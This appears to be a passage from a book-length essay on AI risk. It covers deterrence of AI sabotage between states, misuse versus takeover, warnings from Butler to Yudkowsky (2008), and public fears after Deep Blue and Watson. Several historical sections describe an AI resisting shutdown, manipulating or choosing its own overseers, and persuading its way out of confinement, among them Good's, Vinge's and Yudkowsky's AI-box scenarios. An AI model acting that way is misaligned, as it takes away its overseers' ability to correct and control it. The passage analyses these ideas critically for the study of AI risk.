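Unlike the teams in the model, states can attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this possibility the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state might fear that a rival will build superintelligence and dominate everyone else, or that the rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either fear could lead a government to sabotage the project, secretly by degrading a training run or openly by destroying a data centre.

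The three authors hoped that this threat would keep the peace, because neither superpower would try to race ahead if it knew the other would wreck the attempt. They called the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence works only if the threat is believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the plan in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later stated their main objection bluntly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that an attack must come early enough to prevent superintelligence and do enough damage to succeed.

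States would also have to see how far their rivals had got, which is harder than the plan's authors admit, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a dash for superintelligence in a given year. Spies detect 80 per cent of real attempts, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

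(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 per cent

so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong seven times in ten.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They argued that states would be tempted to use sabotage even without the plan, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a fair answer to critics who think the plan creates the danger, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more credible. If the critics are right that limited sabotage wouldn't work, a frightened government would have to choose between doing nothing and doing something much worse.

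Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would be as valuable as the racers think. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every intellectual task.) A decisive strategic advantage might require a large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its answers. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to race or attack. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain such an advantage could still start a war.

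Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might help one state locate another's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that has discouraged nuclear attack. Even a false belief that an enemy could do this might lead a state to keep its own weapons ready for immediate launch.

Automation could also leave people less time to reconsider an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that automated forces would leave no time for such a judgement, and that one error could set off a "flash war". This would resemble the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading programs wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, except that the market soon recovered, whereas nuclear destruction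 could not be reversed.

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two countries would both be better off if neither raced, but each has a reason to race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the score for a two-sided race to 1 because of the added risks. A country certain that its rival will race would still score more by racing, 1 point against 0, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain unsure what it should do. If a two-sided race were worse than domination by the rival, perhaps because it was likely to end in extinction, the country would do better to hold back.

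Their main argument is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so the realistic choice may be between both holding back, for 3 points each, and both racing, for 1 point each. That depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing, so the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress hinders cooperation as much as deterrence.

### How these dangers compare and combine with takeover

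Misuse requires fewer unproven assumptions than takeover. An AI does not need hidden goals or a long deception to help someone who already wants to do harm, and many people in history have wanted to rule a country or commit mass murder. This makes a serious catastrophe from misuse more plausible than a takeover at any given level of AI ability. The argument is weaker for extinction, because hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, including themselves, and RAND's obstacles apply to human plotters as well. A coup could more plausibly lead to lasting disempowerment, although the plotters would have to hold on to power permanently.

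A race between developers mainly makes the other outcomes more likely. Estimates of takeover risk, including Carlsmith's, already account for competition, so adding a separate figure for racing would count part of the danger twice. The main exception is war between states, which could kill very large numbers of people before anyone had built a superintelligence.

Misuse and takeover may also pull in opposite directions. If alignment turns out to be easy, takeover becomes less likely, but powerful people get AI that reliably obeys them. Suppose that alignment has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If it fails, the risk of takeover is 10 per cent and the risk of catastrophic misuse is 2 per cent. If it succeeds, there is no risk of takeover, but the risk of misuse is 8 per cent. The total is

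(0.4 × 12%) + (0.6 × 8%) = 9.6 per cent.

Raising the chance of successful alignment to 90 per cent cuts the takeover risk from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the total risk falls only to 8.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and aligned AI might also help prevent misuse, but the example shows why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think technical alignment research is enough.

A race between developers can lead to other dangers. A company in a race might spend less on security, which could let criminals steal its model. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that feels unable to stop, as in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, gains little by learning that its system is dangerous.

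A coup could give a misaligned AI an opportunity to take power itself. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily have other people supervise it. They might overthrow the government and then find that the AI would not hand over the country. If the AI did hand it over, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked.

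The remedies can also conflict. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams to reduce the pressure to race, but whoever ran a single merged project would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to misuse the AI. One compromise is a single project with many overseers, who could inspect its AI and use it to check on the people in charge. Rival states would have to agree on the overseers.

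## Warnings and rebuttals from 1863 to 2008

The idea of putting one powerful AI under international control dates back to at least 1962, when the British statistician I. J. Good suggested giving it to the United Nations. Most of the other arguments about AI getting out of control also predate the machines they describe. By 2008, novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists had worked out nearly every step of the takeover scenario and much of the gradual one. Few people had tried to refute these arguments, and hardly anyone had funded research into the problem.

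### Butler's letter and his own reply

In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*). Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machines, arguing that usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. Clocks had shrunk into watches, and he thought large clocks might one day die out as the early reptiles had. Because machines were improving much faster than animals, he concluded that machines would eventually rule the world.

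Butler expected machines to treat people as people treat horses and dogs, rather than massacre them, because they would need someone to feed, repair and build them. RAND's researchers identified this dependence as an obstacle to extinction in 2025. Butler saw that it might not last, since people had every reason to develop machines that could reproduce. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke, but the last point is a serious one about gradually losing control.

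Two years later, Butler rebutted his own warning in the same newspaper. He wrote that it was a mistake to think of machines as living things that would triumph over people, and that they were extra limbs for humans. An umbrella was one, and a railway train was a giant foot that five hundred people could own at once. On this view, the important difference is between rich and poor, because a rich man can command far more limbs. People who think of AI as a tool still tend to worry more about who owns it than about its goals.

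The Czech writer Karel Čapek used Butler's idea of mutual dependence in his play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot". In the play, artificial workers rebel and kill everyone except one man, then discover that they do not know how to make more robots.

### Machines that design better machines

Butler's machines improved only because people improved them. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. He argued that a machine below a critical level of complexity can only make something simpler than itself, but that above this level each machine might make a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, Muehlhauser (2012) judges that von Neumann came very close to describing an intelligence explosion.

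In 1951 the BBC invited Alan Turing to speak on a radio discussion programme, The '51 Society. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He also said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

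Good had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In a 1959 paper for IBM, which Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. This seems to be the first clear description of an intelligence explosion, and it already includes the alignment problem.

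In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty in creating an intelligent machine was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and humans had existed for only about a million of those years. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

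Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a machine might also distrust its improved self, as the AI does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Good also expected that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would probably decide to unite, which he saw as a possible route to world government. In *AI 2027*, a similar bargain leads to the killing of nearly everyone.

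Good's best-known paper, from 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the sentence often leave out the condition. The condition is also circular, because people would have to trust the machine before they could believe its instructions for controlling it. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because competing countries would be unable to stop the machines from taking over.

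### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949, The New York Times asked him for an essay on the machine age but rejected his drafts. In one of them, he warned that machines would do what people asked for rather than what people should have asked for, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. He reached a larger audience with a lecture in December 1959, which the journal Science published the following May.

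Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that people can always control a machine because nothing can come out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was IBM's program for playing draughts, which analysed past games, adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of pieces, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might be able to work out why such a machine acted as it did, but perhaps not until long after it had finished.

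An off switch does not solve this problem, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body.

Wiener's other main concern was that the machine might have the wrong objective. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Similarly, a bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. People who could not interrupt a machine therefore had to check beforehand that its purpose was the one they "really desire", and not just something resembling it.

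Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in Science that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

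A machine's behaviour can be unpredictable even though, as Samuel said, it needs instructions. He gave his own program a way to learn, and it learned to beat him. Good made a similar point in 1962 about a program that compared an isosceles triangle with its mirror image to prove that the base angles are equal. He thought some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have found.

Samuel conceded more than he seems to have realised by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". An AI that resists being switched off so that it can finish labelling beetles has this kind of intention, and Omohundro's 2008 argument about AI drives requires little more. Samuel's reply therefore works against the threat as films portray it, but it barely addresses Wiener's point about badly chosen objectives.

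Some of Wiener's other points are weaker. He argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, citing clever Greek slaves who controlled their Roman masters. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, which may not be true of a machine. The bottle factory is also a poor example of a machine outrunning its operator, since the owner could have counted the bottles at any time during six months of overproduction.

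In February 1964, a few weeks before he died, Wiener put more of the blame on people. He said in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "intellectual laziness", and that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, it would be suicide rather than murder. The outcome he described is closer to gradual loss of control than to takeover. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, whether anyone should stop the technology. Fano compared it to a river, which people can channel with dams but can't keep from reaching the sea.

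Samuel had not changed his mind 17 years later. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and objected to blaming computers for human failings. But he admitted that computers had advanced much further than Wiener expected, and thought this would have made Wiener more afraid.

### Who persuades whom

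Wiener's operator does not know when to press the switch. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, suggested that the machine might also choose the operator. It could recommend older men who were not worried about unemployment and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned or executed.

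The machine can carry out this plan without breaking into anything, by giving advice that people follow until they no longer have any power to refuse. Forbidding it to advise on its own supervision may not prevent this, because its advice on budgets, elections or pensions can affect its supervisors indirectly, and a government that wants good advice has a reason to consult it on everything. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade described the dilemma for leaders. If they restrict what the machine knows, its advice gets worse, and if they don't, they effectively hand over the country. Cade expected nations to accept the second option rather than let a rival dominate them.

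A stricter precaution is to lock the machine up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularised "singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years, he argued, such a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

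Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters, long enough for them to read roughly a page. The prisoner could choose every word on that page carefully, but would have to wait months or years to see how the masters reacted. Speed therefore gives the machine much more time to think, but no more chances to learn what persuades people. Good's plan depends less on speed, because the machine has years to observe its operators and decide which ones to keep.

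In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in a text conversation with a volunteer who had promised to keep it confined and had to keep talking for at least two hours. The first two volunteers let him out. He won only one of three later rounds, which were for more money. He never published the conversations, so it is hard to know what the volunteers were responding to. The results show that some confident people can be persuaded in an evening, but they reveal little about a trained team that has no authority to release the AI.

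### Hurry, or give it up

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence and recommended building them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually destroy any culture that stopped advancing, but that a larger and more capable culture could detect such dangers and survive them. He also thought competition left people very little choice.

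The argument from natural disasters is weak unless they are much more likely than an AI catastrophe or waiting would not make AI safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in a given century, and that another century of safety research would cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 9. Waiting would then add about 0.01 percentage points of risk and remove 1 percentage point. Moravec also thought of the machines as humanity's children and did not mind if they inherited the world.

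Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to the opposite conclusion in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 article in Wired magazine. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for intelligent robots. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, and small groups might misuse them without rare materials or large factories. He called for giving up research that was too dangerous, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

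John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers turned against it. Their reply is reassuring only when a technology causes visible trouble early on, which a treacherous turn would not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that giving up whole fields would require something like a totalitarian state, and would drive the work underground while depriving everyone else of defences. His objection is more damaging, and Joy's own precedent, the treaty banning biological weapons, supports it, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

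### Yudkowsky's two papers

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but he soon decided that such an AI would not be safe by default. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that people wrongly expect machines to have human traits such as resentment and a desire for status. An AI without these traits is less likely to rebel, but it will not be kind unless its designers make it so. He proposed an AI that treats its goals as guesses that may be wrong, and its programmers' corrections as evidence about the right goals. The museum's AI would then treat the points for beetles as an attempt to describe what the staff want, and the planned shutdown as more evidence of what they want. The design fails if the AI becomes confident that it understands the goal better than the people correcting it. Yudkowsky soon considered the paper obsolete.

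His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) returned to von Neumann's critical level, with a nuclear reactor as the comparison. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If *k* is below 1, the total number of improvements that follow from one, including the first, is

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, nothing in the formula stops the growth. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, and that was enough for the reaction to keep doubling. Yudkowsky concluded that AI could improve slowly for years and then very fast, without any dramatic discovery in between. But physicists could measure *k* for uranium before they started the reactor. Nobody could do that for AI in 2008, and *k* may fall as researchers use up the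 easier improvements.

The chapter also distinguished two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the AI does not do what its programmers designed it to do. In a philosophical failure, it works as designed, but the result is terrible. Wiener's war machine is an example of the second kind.

### What followed from the warnings

In 1970 Good hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. By 1980 there was no such association, no research programme and no dedicated funding. Muehlhauser's timeline has only two entries between Good's paper and 1980. One is a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who doubted that people could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do. The other is Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death to gain power in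 secret. Apparently no article cited Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

The next 28 years produced somewhat more. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, recounts that in 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky worried that people might be unable to express what they really wanted from a machine. The Extropians, a mailing list for futurists that began in 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions. Bostrom still wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) that philosophers "ought to start thinking about" the issues. By 2008 the main organisations working on the problem were the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, and both were small. The main association of AI researchers did not convene a panel on it until 2009. By comparison, the American government's Strategic Computing programme spent about a billion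 dollars on AI and related technology between 1983 and 1993.

Science fiction may have contributed to the neglect, but it explains the tone of the discussion better than the lack of research. Good complained in 1965 that the point was seldom made outside it. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, introduced the subject to readers of Fortune with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of popular magazines. The Singularity Institute later felt it had to say that it was not predicting a "robot rebellion". Still, the association with fiction did not stop the journal Science from publishing Wiener or newspapers from reporting his warnings.

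Failed forecasts did more damage. Good's date of 1978 passed without the machine he had predicted, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon was wrong that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Some forecasts were better, such as the one by Wiener's friends, who expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years of 1960. A program called Belle reached that level in 1983. A wrong date does not refute a warning about what would happen if the machine arrived, and Good had argued that even a small chance deserved attention. But people who no longer believed in the machine had little reason to study its dangers.

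The weakness of the machines probably mattered most. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards for combining DNA from different organisms, although nobody had yet been harmed by it. They already had the technique and could test precautions on it. AI researchers in 1975 had nothing comparable, and someone who wanted to study how to control a superintelligence could do little more than write essays. This explains the lack of experiments better than the lack of criticism. In 2012 Muehlhauser asked readers for any criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993. One replied that people do not rebut an idea until it becomes popular.

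## Fears after the machine victories at chess and Jeopardy

Good's papers had few readers, but more than 300 reporters signed up to watch IBM's Deep Blue play Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in Manhattan in May 1997. Deep Blue won. In February 2011 another IBM computer, Watson, beat two record-breaking contestants on the American quiz show Jeopardy! These victories set off four fears: that people were no longer special, that machines would take their jobs, that nobody understood the machines, and that nobody would be able to control them. Only the last has much to do with extinction, and very few people seriously argued for it.

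### How the machines won

Deep Blue searched through its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on, then scored the positions it reached, counting such things as extra pieces and badly placed ones. If one move leads to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or +2, the computer plays the second, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply that scores −3. The computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that 512 purpose-built chips let the machine examine about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, the average time for a move, it could examine 36 billion positions, while Kasparov could examine perhaps 540.

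Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 points to 2 in 1996. In the 1997 match he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth in only 19 moves, after a mistake in a well-known opening. He lost the match by 3½ points to 2½. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, so they did not yet consider Deep Blue the stronger player.

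Jeopardy! contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer, and a wrong answer costs them money. Watson picked out the key words in a clue and searched 15 terabytes of stored text for things associated with them. It then checked the best candidates against the category, the time and place in the clue, and the kind of answer required. Ken Jennings, who lost to Watson, wrote in Slate that this method was uncomfortably like his own. Watson buzzed only when its confidence was high enough. The New Atlantis (2011) noted in a list of Watson's errors that it did not buzz on a clue about a killer in the Harry Potter books, because it rated "Harry Potter" 37 per cent likely and the right answer, Voldemort, 20 per cent.

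Over two games Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Some of the margin came from speed. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds and that it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues in one round.

### The fear of no longer being special

Newsweek put Kasparov on its cover under the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". A week after the match, the journalist Saletan (1997) listed twenty reactions to it, from the crudest to the most sophisticated. The first, which he also thought the most common, was that computers were conquering people. Sorted by subject, the twenty look like this:

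| Subject of the reaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Whether Deep Blue was intelligent, and whether chess could show it | 9 |
| Who was using whom: IBM, its programmers, the machine or Kasparov | 5 |
| Whether the match was a fair test | 4 |
| Computers conquering people | 1 |
| Computers taking jobs | 1 |

These are kinds of argument, not numbers of people, but they show roughly what commentators found worth arguing about. Even "conquering" meant only that machines, which had already replaced human muscles in work such as transport, were now replacing minds.

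*Displacement anxiety* is unease that machines are taking over abilities thought to make humans special. In *IBM's Chess Players* (2008), Bloomfield and Vurdubakis adapted the term from Isaac Asimov's remark that people fear an intelligent machine will supplant them. They illustrated it with a drawing from one of Ray Kurzweil's books. The drawing shows a worried man who has covered his walls with notes about what "only humans can" do, most of which have already fallen to the floor.

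Bloomfield and Vurdubakis studied press coverage of the 1996 and 1997 chess matches and found that anxiety outweighed celebration, though some articles contained both. Reporters compared the computers to monsters, which Bloomfield and Vurdubakis explained using the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that people find a thing monstrous when it crosses a boundary they use to make sense of the world. Here the boundary was between a person who acts and an object that someone uses. They quoted articles rather than counting them, so their finding depends on whether the articles they chose were representative.

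Before his rematch with Deep Blue, Kasparov told USA Today that "brain superiority is something that keeps us in charge of the planet", and wondered what would happen if a machine challenged it in chess. Researchers who fear superintelligence start from much the same idea. But skill at chess does not give anyone that kind of control. Power depends on abilities such as science, strategy and persuasion, and Deep Blue had none of them.

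Many commentators defended human pride by basing it on other qualities. Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel computers, wrote in Newsweek that it was time to move people's self-worth "to a higher perch". Others pointed out that Deep Blue had no emotions and couldn't get a joke. This kind of defence works only until a machine acquires the quality it relies on. In 2011 Kurzweil called Watson a stunning example of computers invading another supposedly unique human ability, the understanding of language.

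Bloomfield and Vurdubakis objected more fundamentally that the contest was between two teams of people and computers, not between a human and a machine. IBM's scientists moved Deep Blue's pieces, decided when it should resign or accept a draw, and adjusted the program between games. A grandmaster, Nick De Firmian, set its opening moves for both of its wins. Kasparov had three computers in his hotel suite. Newspapers cropped the IBM operators out of the photographs.

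The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already made a good case that Deep Blue itself deserves the credit for finding the moves that beat Kasparov. Kasparov had teachers and advisers too, but nobody credits them with his win over Deep Blue in 1996. The machine's human helpers matter more to the question of control, since people who can resign on its behalf are plainly still in charge of it.

IBM tried to calm the anxiety. During the 1996 match its website denied that people and machines were competing and called the event a demonstration of what makes humans "so different from computers". After the 1997 victory C. J. Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said it showed "what technology can do for man". The company promised to use the technology for weather forecasting, drug research and finance. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in TIME in 1996 that he found Deep Blue scary, but his ten-year-old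 son told him not to worry, because people had made the machine and were "just beating ourselves".

Saletan was unconvinced by the word "ourselves". IBM, not humankind, had paid for the machine, and the company's shares rose to a record the day after the match. IBM estimated that the match brought it $500 million of free publicity. Much of that came from the story of man against machine, which IBM was officially playing down.

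### The fear for jobs

Job loss was a minor theme in 1997. The Los Angeles Times reassured readers that Deep Blue could not get a joke or contemplate justice, and Saletan asked when anyone had last been promoted for contemplating justice. He wrote that telephone operators were more intelligent than computers, but that AT&T had still used computers to help eliminate 85 per cent of their jobs.

By 2011 the subject of machines replacing people was hard to avoid. Markoff's report for The New York Times described a step towards machines that would understand people and, perhaps inevitably, replace some of them. A mostly comic Salon piece, *"Jeopardy" confirms our darkest technology fears*, conceded that Watson might eventually make people's jobs irrelevant. Jennings wrote that he and Rutter were the first "knowledge-industry workers" to lose their jobs to the new machines and would not be the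 last.

The difference was that Deep Blue played chess, which few employers pay anyone to do, while Watson answered questions, which many people are paid to do. IBM named the kinds of work it had in mind, including medical diagnosis, business analysis and technical support. It planned an assistant for doctors with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, and thought it might be available in as little as 18 months. Readers who believed these plans had reason to worry about jobs, even if they did not imagine a hostile machine.

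Kasparov made a rival claim in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022), calling himself the first knowledge worker whose job a machine had threatened. Neither he nor Jennings did badly. Kasparov kept his world title, which was not at stake in the match. In a passage quoted by Kleon, Jennings later called losing to Watson "a canny career move" because it brought him articles and talks, and he now hosts *Jeopardy!* Audiences enjoy watching people play even when a machine plays better. Telephone operators, like most workers, had no audience, so their experience is a better guide to how machines affect most jobs.

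### The fear of what nobody understands

Kasparov's own fear was mainly of what he could not understand. After the last game, he said he was afraid when he saw "something that is well beyond my understanding" (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

Kasparov had felt something similar in 1996, when Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that struck him as very human. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that the feeling passed once he learned that the computer had calculated it would win the pawn back six moves later, so the move was not a real sacrifice. He then found the computer's weaknesses and won the match.

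In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up an aggressive queen move that would have won material and made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov believed that only the best human players could find such a move. He asked for printouts of the machine's calculations, but IBM refused to hand them over during the match, and nobody explained the move to him in time. Schaeffer and Plaat had an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three. As it looked further ahead, the queen move turned out worse than it had first seemed, and the bishop move kept the gains without giving Kasparov anything in return.

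Deep Blue's last move of the game was a mistake. It allowed Kasparov to force a draw, through a line of play slightly longer than the computer could search, but he resigned. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov explained that he "trusted the machine's calculations" and assumed it would not have missed a draw. When he learned that it had, he could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move could make such an error, and he hinted that people had helped it. IBM denied this, and there is no evidence for it.

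The world's best player resigned a game he could have saved because he deferred to a computer that was wrong. He trusted Deep Blue because of its reputation and because he could not check its reasoning, not because it deceived him. A minister could accept bad advice from an AI for the same two reasons.

In 2011 hardly anyone complained of being mystified by Watson. Viewers could see its leading answers on screen, along with its confidence in each. Its most famous error, answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", also had an explanation. Its programmers had found that answers often do not match their category, so they designed it to give categories little weight. Its confidence in Toronto was very low, but the final round required an answer.

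### From a chess game to uncontrollable minds

*Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997), which Krauthammer wrote after the rematch, makes the most ambitious argument for the fourth fear. It moves from the second game to a future in which people share the planet with machines they can neither understand nor control. Several of its steps are sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on steps that are not.

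Krauthammer correctly observed that Deep Blue had played like a human, and grandmasters agreed. He concluded that it had passed the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person, though he admitted that passing "for chess only" was a very big caveat. The caveat removes most of the test's value, because success in a single game of chess shows only skill at chess. Passing Turing's test is a sign of general intelligence because the questioner may raise any subject, such as poetry, arithmetic or the weather.

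Krauthammer next claimed that the human style had emerged by accident. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, had said that the team made no effort to imitate human thought and relied on sheer speed. Krauthammer inferred that enough calculation turns into intuition. But the computer didn't rely on speed alone. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reports that IBM had also spent 15 months sending it to "chess school". Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the biggest improvement was in how it judged positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped to tune. Much of its apparent intuition was therefore human chess knowledge, whereas AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, learned much of its skill by playing itself. Later AI systems have supported Krauthammer's general idea better than Deep Blue did. OpenAI's models went from chatting to solving open mathematical problems while their measured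 skill at predicting text improved only modestly.

Krauthammer then argued that human thought comes from neurons and that evolution produced it by making brains larger and more complex, so nothing in principle prevents silicon from doing the same. This is the strongest part of the essay, at least for readers who believe that minds are physical. It shows that a thinking machine is possible, but not that anyone is close to building one. Complexity alone may also not be enough, since evolution selected among brains for what they could do.

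Krauthammer's argument goes wrong about free will. Deep Blue did not always make the same move in the same position, because its 32 linked computers might exchange results in a slightly different order. Krauthammer conceded that this was not free will, but called it a form of "contingency" and suggested that free will grows out of contingency as systems become complex. An AI that threatens people needs a goal, and unpredictability does not provide one. Thunderstorms, for example, are complex and hard to predict but have no goals. A machine that pursued a bad goal in exactly the same way every time could be just as dangerous as an unpredictable one.

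Krauthammer was most frightened by a remark from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, who said of its moves that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Krauthammer concluded that such machines would grow beyond human control. But Campbell meant that nobody could retrace billions of calculations. He knew the rules by which the computer scored positions, and he knew its goal was to win at chess. Developers of modern AI understand their systems less well, because they do not write the systems' goals.

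Even a machine that nobody understands may be easy to stop. Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk* that IBM had turned down Kasparov's request for another match and by October had retired Deep Blue from chess, giving it financial and medical data to analyse. Deep Blue had no means of resisting and no reason to. Wiener's warning that the operators of fast machines may not realise in time that something has gone wrong would have partly supported Krauthammer's step from not understanding a machine to not controlling it. To complete the argument, Krauthammer also needed a machine with a harmful goal, some power outside the game and a reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro supplied such a reason eleven years later with his chess-playing robot.

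Krauthammer's essay ends with creatures that surpass people in logic but feel nothing, which he considered the most terrifying possibility. But lack of feeling is a poor guide to danger, since pocket calculators have no feelings and human tyrants have plenty.

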